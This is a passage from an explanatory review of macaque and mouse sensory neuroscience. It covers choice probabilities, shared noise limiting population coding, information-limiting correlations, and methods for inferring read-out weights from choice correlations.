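Chance drift of the dots in the neuron's preferred direction could produce the effect by itself, because it would increase both the spike count and the chance of a "preferred" answer. Britten and colleagues therefore showed the same pattern of dots on every trial of a given stimulus while recording 43 neurons in two monkeys. These neurons' choice probabilities did not differ significantly from those of 108 other neurons in the same animals, which were tested with patterns that changed on every trial. In a third monkey, they recorded 24 neurons while mixing trials of repeated and changing patterns at 0% coherence, and again found no significant difference between the two conditions.

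They then tested whether the effect depended on the neuron being useful for the task. For 33 neurons, they moved the point the monkey had to look at so that the dots fell outside the neuron's receptive field. The monkey did the same task, but the neuron's firing now carried little information about the answer, and its choice probability dropped to slightly below 0.5. For 45 neurons, they left the dots in the receptive field but rotated the axis of motion by roughly 90 degrees. The choice probabilities fell but stayed above 0.5. It would have been surprising if the effect had disappeared completely, because it was hard to find an axis along which a neuron responded equally to both directions.

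These results make a general change in alertness an unlikely explanation. Macke and Nienborg (2019) add in *Choice (-history) correlations in sensory cortex* that greater alertness would affect neurons with opposite preferences in the same way. To produce choice probabilities above 0.5 in both groups, greater alertness would have to accompany rightward choices when the electrode happened to be next to a neuron preferring rightward motion, and leftward choices when the neuron preferred leftward motion.

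If a monkey relies more on its more sensitive neurons, the most sensitive ones should also have the highest choice probabilities. Across all 299 neurons, those with lower thresholds did tend to predict the choice better (the correlation between threshold and choice probability was −0.328). But this held in only two of the four monkeys, with a correlation of −0.562 across those two and a non-significant −0.074 across the other two. The other two also had the lowest choice probabilities, which may have made the relationship harder to detect. A later study of primary visual cortex, *Weak evidence for neural correlates of task-switching in macaque V1*, also failed to find the relationship, although its task and recording methods differed from those of earlier experiments.

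### Whether the decision changes the neuron

A choice probability above 0.5 could mean that the neuron influences the decision or that the decision influences the neuron. Britten and colleagues tried to use timing to distinguish the two. They took 75 neurons with choice probabilities significantly above 0.5 and averaged their responses at 0% coherence. Responses on "preferred" and "null" trials did not differ before the dots appeared. A difference emerged within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the response and stayed constant until the dots vanished two seconds later. They expected feedback from the decision to grow gradually as the monkey made up its mind, so they concluded that the signal ran from the neurons to the decision.

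However, that argument assumes that the monkeys used the dots equally throughout the two seconds. In the 2009 reaction-time experiment, two other monkeys took only about 0.6 to 0.7 seconds to respond at 0% coherence. If the monkeys in the 1996 study also decided early, the neurons' later spikes could not have affected the choice, and the difference should have faded.

Nienborg and Cumming (2009), in *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron's causal effect*, directly measured which moments of the stimulus influenced the choice. Two monkeys judged whether a patch of dots looked nearer or farther than its surroundings. The depth cue was disparity, the small difference between the positions of the dots in the two eyes, and it changed randomly 96 times a second for two seconds. The experimenters subtracted the average sequence of disparities before "far" choices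 from the average before "near" choices, which showed how much each moment affected the answer. They also recorded 76 neurons in V2, the visual area next to V1.

The stimulus influenced the monkeys' choices mostly at the beginning of the trial, and less as the trial went on. If choice probability came only from noise that the neurons passed on to the decision, it should have declined too. Instead, in the 57 neurons with choice probabilities above 0.5, it levelled off after about 500 milliseconds.

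Reward size provided a second test. When the monkeys could earn more, they performed better and made more use of the stimulus, so noise in the sensory neurons should have affected their choices more. But choice probabilities were lower on those trials. Nienborg and Cumming suggest that the monkeys began each trial with a bias towards near or far, and that this bias altered the neurons' activity but affected the choice less when the monkeys paid more attention to the stimulus.

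The neurons also responded more strongly to every disparity when the monkey chose their preferred depth. Their responses were multiplied by 1.16 on average, more than the irregularity of their firing could explain. Nienborg and Cumming acknowledge that the recorded neurons might have had no influence on the choice themselves but shared noise with neurons that did. They grant that a rich enough version of this account could also explain the data, but they consider feedback the simpler explanation because multiplied responses of this kind are characteristic of attention to a particular feature.

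This kind of feedback could also explain some of the 1996 evidence. If a bias multiplies a neuron's response, it will have little visible effect before the dots appear, when there is hardly any response to multiply. Even at 0% coherence, a monkey's expectation of rightward motion may both make it answer "right" more often and increase the activity of neurons that prefer rightward motion. Britten and colleagues argued that attention couldn't explain choice probability at 0% coherence because there were no correct answers for it to improve, but that argument applies to general attention rather than to an expectation about direction.

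### Why a brain might send its beliefs back

Haefner, Berkes and Fiser (2018), in *The implications of perception as probabilistic inference for correlated neural variability*, explain why a brain might use such feedback. In their model, a sensory neuron represents how strongly the brain believes a feature is present, given the image and the brain's prior expectations. When the animal starts to believe that the answer is "vertical", it expects vertical patterns, and this expectation increases the activity of neurons that prefer them, even when the image contains only noise. The increased activity looks like more evidence for "vertical". Because of this loop, early evidence influences the choice more than late evidence does, while the neurons' activity becomes more strongly linked to the choice during the trial. The model therefore reproduces the opposite trends that Nienborg and Cumming found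 in V2.

The model also weakens some earlier arguments for the forward explanation. Feedback about a left-right decision would go mainly to neurons that distinguish left from right, so rotating the task should reduce choice probability under either explanation. *Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference* shows that feedback should also produce the highest choice probabilities in the most sensitive neurons, which the forward explanation also predicts if the brain weights the neurons optimally.

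Later recordings support a mixture of forward and backward signals. Macke and Nienborg conclude from comparisons like the one in V2 that feedback dominates at least the later part of a trial, while the early part can still reflect the neurons' influence on the decision. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* reports an early, steady choice signal in one monkey's V2 that resembles the 1996 result, alongside the V1 signal whose timing suggests feedback. *Readout and delayed transmission of initial afferent V1 activity* used scalp electrodes in people and found that the first response of V1 predicted their judgements of contrast. This response seems too early to contain feedback from a decision about the same stimulus, although it could reflect an earlier expectation. The effect is delicate, since a machine-learning analysis of the same data did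 not find it.

Some choice signals in MT cannot be evidence used to make the decision. *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding* reports choice probabilities above 0.7 in the half-second before the monkey's eye movement, after the dots had disappeared. These values come from the combined activity of the recorded neurons, so they are not comparable with a value of 0.55 for a single cell.

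*Can Serial Dependencies in Choices and Neural Activity Explain Choice Probabilities?* found that the monkey's previous choices made no appreciable contribution to choice probability. They could have contributed by creating an initial bias that fed back to sensory neurons. Either this feedback is weaker than other experiments suggest, or previous choices affect the decision without feeding back to these neurons.

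### Planning the eye movement

Monkeys usually answer by moving their eyes, so a neuron that appears to predict the judgement may instead be predicting the movement. Laamerad, Liu and Pack (2023), in *Decision-related activity and movement selection in primate visual cortex*, separated the two in MT. Their monkeys looked in the direction they judged the motion to be going. The eye movement for the preferred direction went towards the receptive field at some recording sites and away from it at others. If choice probability reflects only the judgement, it should be similar in both groups of sites.

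| Stimulus and stage of training | Towards the receptive field | Away from the receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| Striped patterns, before training with dots | 0.513 | 0.512 |
| Dots, after training | 0.527 | 0.488 |
| Striped patterns, after training | 0.550 | 0.487 |

After training with dots, the neurons fired more before eye movements towards their receptive fields, even when the movement was the wrong answer. The two groups distinguished the stimuli equally well, so a difference in sensitivity does not explain the result. For dots, the average choice probability across all sites was only 0.51. Most of the choice probability in this experiment therefore depended on the direction of the eye movement. The stimulus lasted only 67 milliseconds, compared with two seconds in 1996, so eye movements may not explain as much of the choice probability measured then. But the 1996 task also paired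 each direction of motion with an eye movement in that direction, and Britten and colleagues did not separate the judgement from the planned movement.

The movement-related signal appeared about 68 milliseconds after the stimulus, as soon as the neurons began to respond, so an early choice signal does not by itself show that a neuron is supplying evidence about motion. But the movement signal may do more than reflect the decision, because silencing the same part of MT after training biased the monkeys' eye movements away from the affected receptive fields.

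A neuron's choice signal can also be unrelated to its stimulus preference. Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, recorded from two brain areas while monkeys judged their own movement. In the dorsal medial superior temporal area, tuning mostly reflected sensory input. In the ventral intraparietal area, choice signals dominated, and a neuron's stimulus preference did not predict which choice it fired more for. Choice probability can misrepresent such neurons because it measures their choice signal relative to their preferred stimulus.

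Recordings alone generally cannot show whether a neuron affects the choice or the choice affects the neuron, however many neurons they include. As Macke and Nienborg explain, either can produce exactly the same correlation. Telling them apart requires an intervention, an additional assumption or a task designed to separate them.

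## How shared noise limits what many neurons add

In the two-second experiments of 1992, the average MT neuron's threshold was only 1.19 times the monkey's. This is puzzling if the monkey averages many such neurons. If their noise were independent, the average of 100 neurons would be ten times as sensitive as a single neuron, and the monkey's threshold would have been about an eighth of the measured value.

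Britten and colleagues considered two explanations: a few independent neurons, or a larger pool with shared noise. The low choice probabilities count against the first, so the question is how much a pool gains when its neurons share noise.

### The gain from averaging

Suppose each of N neurons fires more for rightward than for leftward motion by the same amount Δ, and its response to either stimulus has standard deviation σ. One neuron's sensitivity is then d′(1) = Δ/σ. Averaging the neurons' responses leaves Δ unchanged, so it can improve sensitivity only by reducing the noise.

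The variance of the sum of N responses is made up of N variances, each equal to σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², where ρ is the noise correlation between any two neurons. Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N²:

variance of the average = σ² · [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

The sensitivity of the average is Δ divided by the square root of this variance:

d′(N) = d′(1) · √[N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)].

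Sensitivity grows without limit as the square root of N when ρ is zero, but a positive ρ caps the gain at 1/√ρ, however many neurons are pooled.

| Neurons averaged | Gain at ρ = 0 | Gain at ρ = 0.01 | Gain at ρ = 0.12 | Gain at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Ceiling | none | 10.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

If the noise correlation between neurons is 0.12, pooling ten of them gives more than double the sensitivity of one, the next 90 add about a quarter, and the 900 after that add 3%. Averaging removes each neuron's private noise but leaves the noise they share. The correlation is easy to overlook in any one pair, since one neuron's fluctuations account for only about 1.4% of the variance in the other's.

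### Measuring pairs of neurons in MT

Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, recorded pairs of neurons simultaneously while showing the same stimuli repeatedly. The correlation between the spike counts of paired neurons averaged 0.12. They called this correlation relatively weak but calculated that it could substantially limit what a pool of neurons can signal.

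In 2001, Newsome's laboratory published a closer analysis of these recordings, which came from 107 pairs of MT neurons in three monkeys. A single electrode recorded both neurons in each pair, so they were always close neighbours. The correlation was about 0.2 for pairs with similar preferences and near zero for pairs with very different preferences. The neurons that share the most noise are therefore those that prefer the same direction, which are the ones a monkey would benefit from averaging.

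The shared noise consisted mostly of fluctuations lasting 10 to 100 milliseconds. It was about as strong before the dots appeared as while they were moving, and the fast component did not differ between the monkey's two choices. It was also similar when the monkey only had to look at a central point. These results make it unlikely that feedback from the decision caused most of the correlation in these pairs. Random differences between dot patterns inflated the correlation estimates by at most 20%.

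The correlation only partly explains why the monkeys were not more sensitive. With ρ = 0.12, averaging 100 neurons like those in the 1992 sample would still give a threshold only 0.43 times the monkey's. The gap is much smaller in the reaction-time experiment, because its neurons were less sensitive relative to the monkeys. There, a pool with the same size and correlation would have thresholds 0.96 and 0.79 times those of the two monkeys. That experiment's shorter counting window should not change the correlation much, because the shared fluctuations are even shorter than the window.

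### Simulating the whole decision

In 1996, Newsome's laboratory simulated the decision, aiming for one model that reproduced the monkeys' thresholds, the choice probabilities and the modest correlation between neurons. They drew neurons from the recorded MT data and grouped them into pools that preferred opposite directions. The model's choice was the direction whose pool had the higher average response. They could then calculate thresholds and choice probabilities for the simulated monkey as they had for the real ones.

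Large pools of neurons with independent noise cannot produce choice probabilities well above 0.5. If all the neurons are identical, their responses are normally distributed and the two pools share no noise, the choice probability can be calculated for each pool size. With one neuron in each pool, a neuron and its antineuron, it is 0.83. With 100 independent neurons in each pool, it is only 0.53, and it approaches 0.5 as the pools grow because each neuron has less influence on the average. If the neurons within each pool have a correlation of 0.12, however, the choice probability levels off at about 0.61. Each neuron then predicts the choice mainly because it fluctuates with the others in its pool.

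A choice probability of 0.61 is higher than the measured 0.55, and the pool is still more sensitive than the 1992 monkeys. Extra noise in the comparison of the pools could bring both close to the data. The total noise in the comparison would have to grow by a factor of 2.2 to lower the choice probability to 0.55. The pool's advantage over a single neuron would shrink by the same factor, from 2.9 to 1.3, which would put the pool's threshold at about 0.9 times the monkey's.

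The best simulations used pools of at least 100 weakly correlated neurons. They included noise added after averaging, but it was small compared with a single neuron's noise. They also needed a wider range of sensitivities than the recorded sample contained, presumably because the real pools include neurons that prefer stimuli other than the one shown. This is plausible for a monkey that has to judge a new patch of dots every day, although the simulations did not test it independently.

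The estimate of at least 100 neurons depends on the model. Parker cites correlations of 0.15 to 0.18 and a resulting pool of 50 to 100 neurons. He also describes an objection by Ghose and Harrison, who had monkeys respond as soon as they detected a brief event. The neurons' signals differed strongly between detected and missed events, which suggests that choice probabilities measured over long periods may underestimate how closely single neurons relate to a decision.

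Some data can be explained without correlated noise. *A computational relationship between thalamic sensory neural responses and contrast perception* models how neurons in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex, support contrast detection. Pools of about 30 to 250 neurons reproduced both the thresholds and the choice probabilities without significant correlation, provided that more sensitive neurons had larger weights. Single neurons there are much less sensitive than the animal, so pools of this size did not exceed the animal's sensitivity even without shared noise. The choice probabilities are also easier to explain without shared noise in pools of this size. In the calculation with identical neurons, 30 independent neurons on each side give a choice probability of 0.56, and 250 give 0.52.

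The MT simulations also assumed that noise was independent between the two pools of neurons with opposite preferred directions. Newsome's laboratory later found positive correlations among all MT neurons that respond to the same part of the visual field, whatever their preferred direction. Subtracting one pool's average from the other's cancels the noise they share. This raises the ceiling on the gain from 1/√ρ to 1/√(ρ − ρ′), where ρ is the correlation within each pool and ρ′ is the correlation between the pools. With ρ = 0.2 and ρ′ = 0.1, the ceiling rises from 2.2 to 3.2.

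### When a read-out can subtract shared noise

Two neurons are enough to show why shared noise can be harmless or even useful. In a plot of one neuron's response against the other's, each trial is a point. Repeating one stimulus produces a cloud of points, and changing the stimulus moves the centre of the cloud. The stimuli are easy to tell apart if the cloud is narrow in the direction its centre moves.

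Suppose two neurons each have a d′ of 1. If their noise is independent, the cloud of their joint responses is round and the best combination of the two has a d′ of 1.41. A noise correlation of 0.5 stretches the cloud along the diagonal where both neurons fire more or both fire less.

If both neurons prefer rightward motion, a change from left to right moves the cloud along its long axis. Shared noise then looks like a change in direction, and the pair's d′ falls to 1.15. If the neurons have opposite preferences, the same change moves the cloud along its short axis. Subtracting one response from the other cancels much of the noise and adds the two signals, so d′ rises to 2.

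A neuron that does not respond to the stimulus at all, and so fails the sensitivity claim, can also improve the read-out. If its response has a correlation of 0.5 with that of a neuron whose d′ is 1, it provides a partial measurement of that neuron's noise. Subtracting half of its response from the other neuron's raises d′ to 1.15.

The same reasoning applies to any number of neurons. Pernice and Azeredo da Silveira (2017), in *Interpretation of Correlated Neural Variability from Models of Feed-Forward and Recurrent Circuits*, give the best linear weights for telling two stimuli apart:

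w = (C₁ + C₂)⁻¹ (r₁ − r₂).

Here r₁ and r₂ list the neurons' average responses to the two stimuli, while C₁ and C₂ contain the variances and covariances of their noise. The inverse gives less weight to noisy combinations of neurons than to reliable ones, whereas an equally weighted average ignores these differences.

The ceiling of 1/√ρ depends on having identical neurons. Keep the same correlation ρ between all pairs, but let the neurons' individual d′ values vary around an average of m with a variance of v. With the best weights,

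d′(N)² = m² · N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) + v · N / (1 − ρ).

The first term is the square of the pooling formula and levels off at m²/ρ. The second grows in proportion to N, so there is no ceiling if the neurons differ at all in d′. Take 100 neurons with ρ = 0.12, half with a d′ of 1.5 and half with a d′ of 0.5. Their average d′ is 1 and the variance is 0.25, so the best read-out reaches a d′ of 6.0, compared with 2.8 for the equal average. The best read-out gains by subtracting the insensitive half from the sensitive half, which removes the noise they share but leaves some signal, because the sensitive half has more of it.

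Real neurons vary a lot, so the 1994 explanation holds only if the brain averages them without using these differences. If the brain uses the best weights, a large pool can far outperform the monkey despite a correlation of 0.12.

### Noise that looks like a change in the stimulus

Moreno-Bote, Beck and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, identified the one pattern of shared noise that no read-out can subtract. In a task that requires detecting a small rotation of a set of stripes, for example, each neuron's average response changes by a certain amount per degree, and f′ lists these amounts for the whole population. If the neurons fluctuate together in proportion to f′, they respond exactly as they would to a slightly rotated stimulus.

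Write the covariance of the neurons' responses as

Σ = Σ₀ + ε · f′f′ᵀ,

where Σ₀ contains all the other noise and f′f′ᵀ is the table of products of the neurons' slopes. The number ε is the variance of the apparent rotation. If ε is 1 squared degree, the population behaves as if the stripes moved by a random angle on each trial, with a standard deviation of 1 degree.

Any linear read-out that estimates the angle can be scaled so that its output rises by one degree when the stripes rotate by one degree. The noise in Σ₀ then gives the output a variance that depends on the weights, and the apparent rotation adds ε to that variance. No choice of weights can reduce the added ε, because a read-out insensitive to the apparent rotation would also be insensitive to real rotations.

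Information, in the sense of linear Fisher information, is one divided by the smallest variance that such a read-out can achieve. If the population would carry information I₀ without the apparent rotation, its smallest variance is 1/I₀. Adding ε gives 1/I = 1/I₀ + ε, or

I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀).

As neurons are added, I₀ can grow without limit, but I can never exceed 1/ε. For a small rotation δ, d′ equals δ√I, so it cannot exceed δ/√ε. If √ε is 1 degree, no read-out can achieve a d′ above 1 for a rotation of 1 degree, however many neurons it uses.

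Moreno-Bote and colleagues warn that these correlations are probably very small and hidden beneath others that do not limit information, so pairwise measurements could easily miss them. For example, suppose the average responses of 1,000 neurons change by a tenth of a standard deviation per degree, half upwards and half downwards. If their noise is independent, I₀ is 1,000 × 0.1², or 10 per squared degree. Adding an apparent rotation with ε = 1 reduces the information to 10/11, or 0.91.

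That elevenfold loss comes from noise correlations of about 0.01 in magnitude. They are positive for pairs whose responses change in the same direction and negative for pairs whose responses change in opposite directions, so their average across all pairs is almost exactly zero. A correlation measured over 500 trials has a standard error of about 0.045. It would take roughly 40,000 trials for a correlation of 0.01 in one pair to be twice its standard error.

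Pairwise correlations can also mislead because pools with the same correlations can differ in how much their shared noise matters. In *Impact of correlated neural activity on decision making performance*, Cain and Shea-Brown (2012) compared two model pools with the same firing rates and the same correlation ρ between every pair of neurons. In one, each neuron has its own spike train, plus a few spikes that occur in all the neurons at once. An ideal observer can recognise these as single events and count them once, so the correlation does little harm. In the other, each neuron copies a random share of the spikes in one hidden train. The observer can at best reconstruct that train, so the pool is never equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent neurons, or about eight at ρ = 0.12. Only recordings of three or more neurons at once could distinguish the models.

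### Recording from hundreds and thousands of neurons

Measuring how information grows with the number of neurons is easier than looking for the limiting noise in individual pairs. In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations shows signatures of information-limiting correlations* (2021), Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues measured this growth in the primary visual cortex of mice. They used calcium imaging, in which active neurons light up under a microscope, to record 273 to 386 neurons at once. Over 16 sessions, four mice passively watched faint stripes drift in one of eight directions.

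For each pair of directions, the experimenters calculated how much information a linear read-out could extract from random subsets of the neurons. They did not use percent correct, because it levels off near 100% whether or not the neurons share noise. Information from independent neurons adds up, so any bend in the curve of information against number of neurons is a sign of correlated noise. They kept the neurons with little or no tuning, about a third of the total, because these neurons can help a read-out subtract noise.

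The information grew more slowly than the number of neurons. To check that correlations were responsible, Kafashan and colleagues shuffled each neuron's responses separately among trials with the same stimulus, so that one neuron's response on a trial was paired with another neuron's response from a different trial. This removes the noise correlations but preserves each neuron's average and variance. After shuffling, information grew linearly with the number of neurons and was higher in every dataset.

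Shuffling makes the neurons independent, so the straight line is expected. The gap between the real and shuffled data is more useful because it shows that correlations reduced the information in these populations. Correlations can also increase information, as they do for the two neurons with opposite preferences, where shuffling would lower d′ from 2 to 1.41. The gap does not prove that there is a ceiling, because ordinary correlations can reduce information without limiting its growth.

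To estimate a ceiling, Kafashan and colleagues relied on the theory of information-limiting correlations. If I₀ grows in proportion to the number of neurons, I₀ = cN, then

1/I = 1/(cN) + ε.

A plot of 1/I against 1/N is a straight line that meets the vertical axis at ε. From this growth they predicted that tens of thousands of neurons would carry 95% of the information about direction, although this part of the mouse's brain has hundreds of thousands. Most neurons carried some information, but much of it was redundant.

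If 95% of the information requires 20,000 neurons, the formula implies that 330 neurons carry only about 24% of it. The data therefore cover only the early part of the curve, and the estimated ceiling depends on the theory holding for much larger populations.

Neuroscience News' *Misfiring from jittery neurons sets fundamental limit on perception* describes another experiment on mice that suggests a limit. The researchers swept 16 laser beams across the visual cortex while the mice saw one of two similar striped images. Some neurons signalled the wrong image on some trials, and they tended to do so together because their noise was correlated.

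A talk abstract listed on World Wide, a site for scientific seminars, reports much finer coding in recordings of up to 50,000 neurons at once in the mouse visual cortex. The smallest difference in orientation that could be read out was 0.35 degrees from the primary visual cortex and 0.37 degrees from higher visual areas. According to the abstract, these thresholds are almost 100 times smaller than those of mice in behavioural experiments, and neither the stimuli nor the animals' state of arousal could explain the difference.

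By comparison, Kafashan and colleagues estimated a threshold of about 15.2 degrees, at 80% correct, for one of their recorded populations. Population size explains only part of the difference. Going from about 330 neurons to 50,000 multiplies the information by at most about 150, if it grows linearly, which would reduce the threshold to 1.2 degrees. The low contrast of their stripes, only 10%, may also contribute, and they measured the direction of drift rather than orientation.

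The two results also conflict less than they appear to, because information can have a ceiling even when coding is very fine, as long as ε is small. A threshold of 0.35 degrees only requires the apparent rotation to have a standard deviation of a fraction of a degree. The remaining disagreement is about whether the ceiling in the visual cortex is low enough to explain the animal's performance.

The gap between neural and behavioural thresholds depends as much on the behavioural estimate as on the neural one. Kafashan and colleagues list earlier behavioural estimates for mice that range from 6.6 degrees to between 30 and 40 degrees. The factor of almost 100 fits the upper end of that range. A neural threshold of 0.35 degrees is still about 19 times finer than the lowest estimate. The population with a threshold of 15.2 degrees falls in the middle of the range, but if it carries only 24% of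 the available information, the threshold with all of that information would be about 7 degrees. None of the earlier behavioural studies used exactly the same stimuli, and the mice in this experiment had no task to perform. Both comparisons therefore lack the main strength of the MT experiments, which measured neural and behavioural thresholds on the same trials.

If the finer estimate is right, shared noise in the mouse's visual cortex does not limit the mouse's performance. Most of the information must be lost later, either because the read-out uses poor weights or because further noise enters after the visual cortex. The talk abstract offers some evidence for this. In a discrimination task, variability in the primary visual cortex could not explain the variability in the mice's behaviour.

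## What choice correlations reveal about read-out weights

Comparing thresholds cannot distinguish poor read-out weights from noise that enters after the visual cortex. It also cannot separate the effect of how many neurons the brain uses from the effect of how long it counts their spikes. Wohrer and Machens (2013), in *Percept formation from neural populations in sensory decision-making tasks*, point out that with independent neurons, sensitivity grows with the square root of the product of neuron number and counting time, so a few neurons counted for a long time can produce the same threshold as many neurons counted briefly. But the choice probabilities would differ between the two cases, because each neuron has more influence in a small group.

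Shared noise makes it harder to infer read-out weights from choice probabilities, because a neuron's choice probability then also depends on the weights of other neurons. In *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, Haefner, Gerwinn and colleagues (2013) derived the exact relationship between choice probabilities, read-out weights and noise.

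### From weights to choice probabilities

In the standard model, the brain multiplies each neuron's response by a weight and adds the results to get a sum, y. The animal answers "preferred" when y exceeds a criterion. The choice correlation of neuron k is the correlation between its response and y over repeats of the same stimulus.

The covariance between neuron k and y has two parts. One is the neuron's own variance times its weight. The other comes from every other neuron, and equals that neuron's weight times its covariance with neuron k. If w lists the weights and Σ contains the variances and covariances, the total is (Σw)ₖ, and the variance of y is wᵀΣw. The choice correlation is therefore

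Cₖ = (Σw)ₖ / √(Σₖₖ · wᵀΣw).

An experimenter sees only the choice, not y. But if the neuron's response and y are normally distributed and both choices are equally common, the choice correlation determines the choice probability:

CP = ½ + (2/π) · arctan[C/√(2 − C²)].

To see why, take two independent trials and ask how often y is above the criterion on the first, y is below it on the second, and the neuron responds more on the first. The first response minus the second has a correlation of C/√2 with how far y lies above the criterion on the first trial, and the same correlation with how far y lies below it on the second. The standard formula for the probability that three normal variables are all positive gives 1/8 + arcsin(C/√2)/(2π). The two values of y fall on the required sides a quarter of the time, so the choice probability is four times this number, or ½ + (2/π) · arcsin(C/√2), which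 equals the arctangent formula.

For weak correlations, the choice probability is about ½ + 0.45C, where C is the choice correlation. The pooled MT choice probability of 0.55 therefore corresponds to a choice correlation of 0.11, so a typical neuron shares only about 1.2% of its variance with y.

### Choice signals in unread neurons

Suppose the brain reads one neuron (weight 1) and ignores another (weight 0), and their noise correlation is 0.2. The formula then gives the ignored neuron a choice correlation of 0.2 and a choice probability of 0.59, which is higher than the MT average even though that neuron has no influence on the choice.

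The more neurons the brain reads, the harder it is to tell from a neuron's choice probability whether it is one of them. Suppose the brain reads two opposing pools of 100 neurons each, with a noise correlation of 0.12 within each pool and none between them. A neuron in one pool has a choice probability of 0.615. A neuron that the brain doesn't read, but that has the same noise correlation with that pool, has a choice probability of 0.607. It would take about 20,000 trials to reduce the standard error of one choice probability to half of this difference.

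A neuron can also influence the decision and still have a choice probability of exactly 0.5. In the earlier example, an untuned neuron has a noise correlation of 0.5 with a sensitive one, and the best read-out subtracts half of the untuned neuron's response. This leaves the untuned neuron uncorrelated with y, so its choice probability is at chance even though its weight is not zero.

### Recovering the weights

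Rearranging the formula gives the weights, up to a constant that scales them all:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹c, where cₖ = Cₖ · √Σₖₖ.

For two neurons with equal variance and a noise correlation of ρ, the read-out weights are in the ratio (C₁ − ρC₂) : (C₂ − ρC₁), where C₁ and C₂ are the neurons' choice correlations. If these are 1 and 0.2 and ρ = 0.2, the ratio is 0.96 to 0, so the calculation correctly gives the unread neuron a weight of zero.

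This is the same calculation as a linear regression of y on the neurons' responses, and it fails in the same way when a relevant variable is missing. Suppose the brain reads only one neuron, but the experimenter misses it and records two unread neurons instead. These two are independent of each other but have correlations of 0.3 and 0.1 with the missing neuron. The calculation gives them weights in the ratio 3 to 1, although both true weights are zero. To recover the weights reliably, the experimenter needs recordings from all the neurons that the brain reads, including those in other areas.

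Measurement error would remain a problem even if every neuron were recorded. In a pool of 100 neurons with a noise correlation of 0.12, the pattern in which all of them rise and fall together has a variance of 12.9, if each neuron's own variance is 1. Any pattern of differences between the neurons has a variance of 0.88. The inverse of Σ divides by these variances, so it magnifies errors in the differences about 15 times as much as errors in the shared pattern. With 200 trials, each choice correlation has a standard error of about 0.09. In the example with two pools, the error in each neuron's weight would be about five times the weight itself, even if the experimenter knew Σ exactly. Σ must also be estimated, and for 1,000 neurons it has about half a million different entries.

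*Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* (Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues, 2018) argues that experimenters can still learn about the weights at a coarser scale. If the brain relied mainly on patterns with little noise, only a tiny fraction of each neuron's fluctuations would reach the decision, and choice correlations would be too small to measure. Since they are measurable, experimenters should learn the most about the read-out from the few strongest noise patterns. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues use this to estimate how much the brain relies on a whole area rather than on each cell. Wohrer and Machens also avoid estimating individual weights. They use small samples of neurons to estimate how many neurons contribute and how long the brain counts their spikes, and their method recovered both from a simulated network.

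### A test for optimal weights

It is much easier to test whether the weights are optimal than to recover them. For a small change in the stimulus, the best linear weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹f′, where f′ lists how much each neuron's average response changes. Multiplying these weights by Σ leaves only f′. The choice correlation then reduces to

Cₖ = d′ₖ / d′(behaviour),

where d′ₖ is the neuron's own sensitivity. Equivalently, it is the animal's threshold divided by the neuron's threshold. The noise correlations have disappeared, so an experimenter can apply the test to one neuron at a time.

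The test works because optimal weights balance signal against noise. If the brain slightly increases neuron k's weight, the signal in y grows according to the neuron's sensitivity, and the noise grows according to its covariance with y. At the optimum, these two effects cancel for every neuron. If a neuron's choice correlation is larger than the predicted ratio, lowering its weight would improve the decision, and if it is smaller, raising the weight would.

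For example, the previous section described a pool of 100 neurons, half with a d′ of 1.5 and half with a d′ of 0.5. With a noise correlation of 0.12, averaging the neurons equally gives a d′ of 2.8, and the best weights give 6.0.

| Read-out | Neuron's d′ | Predicted by the test | Actual choice correlation | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
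| Best weights | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Best weights | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.54 |

Equal averaging makes sensitive and insensitive neurons equally predictive of the choice. In the MT data, more sensitive neurons predicted the choice better in two monkeys but not clearly in the other two, so only the first two monkeys' data resemble the pattern expected from the best weights.

If the brain read 10,000 such neurons with the best weights, d′ would be about 53 and even the sensitive neurons would have choice probabilities of only 0.51. Measurable choice probabilities therefore suggest that something restricts the information the brain extracts. In *How Can Single Sensory Neurons Predict Behavior?*, Pitkow, Liu and colleagues (2015) propose that either the brain reads the neurons nearly optimally but information-limiting correlations restrict the information they carry, or it reads them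 poorly because it ignores the fine structure of their noise. Choice correlations measured while monkeys judged the direction of their own movement fitted the first possibility, both in the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd) and in two groups of neurons earlier in the pathway, the vestibular and cerebellar nuclei.

Neurons in the ventral intraparietal area also fitted the prediction and had particularly large choice correlations, but the area did not appear to influence behaviour. A neuron that is not read out can still fit the prediction if the noise that limits the animal's sensitivity looks exactly like a change in the stimulus and also reaches that neuron. The neuron then responds to the noise as it would to a real change, so its choice correlation is d′ₖ/d′(behaviour) even though its weight is zero. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues could explain the data from this area and MSTd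 by giving the ventral intraparietal area either too much or too little weight, depending on the structure of the noise.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it. *Decision-Related Activity in Macaque V2 for Fine Disparity Discrimination* (Clery, Cumming and Nienborg, 2017) reports a failure for fine judgements of depth. In *Dissociation of choice formation and choice-correlated activity in macaque visual cortex* (2017), two monkeys discriminated orientations, and both the animals and their V1 and V2 neurons were highly sensitive. One monkey nevertheless showed no choice-related activity. In the other, neurons fired less when the monkey chose their preferred orientation, the opposite of what would be expected from an optimal linear read-out. A failure does not rule out an efficient nonlinear read-out, for which *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* develops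 a more general test.

### What the test predicts for MT

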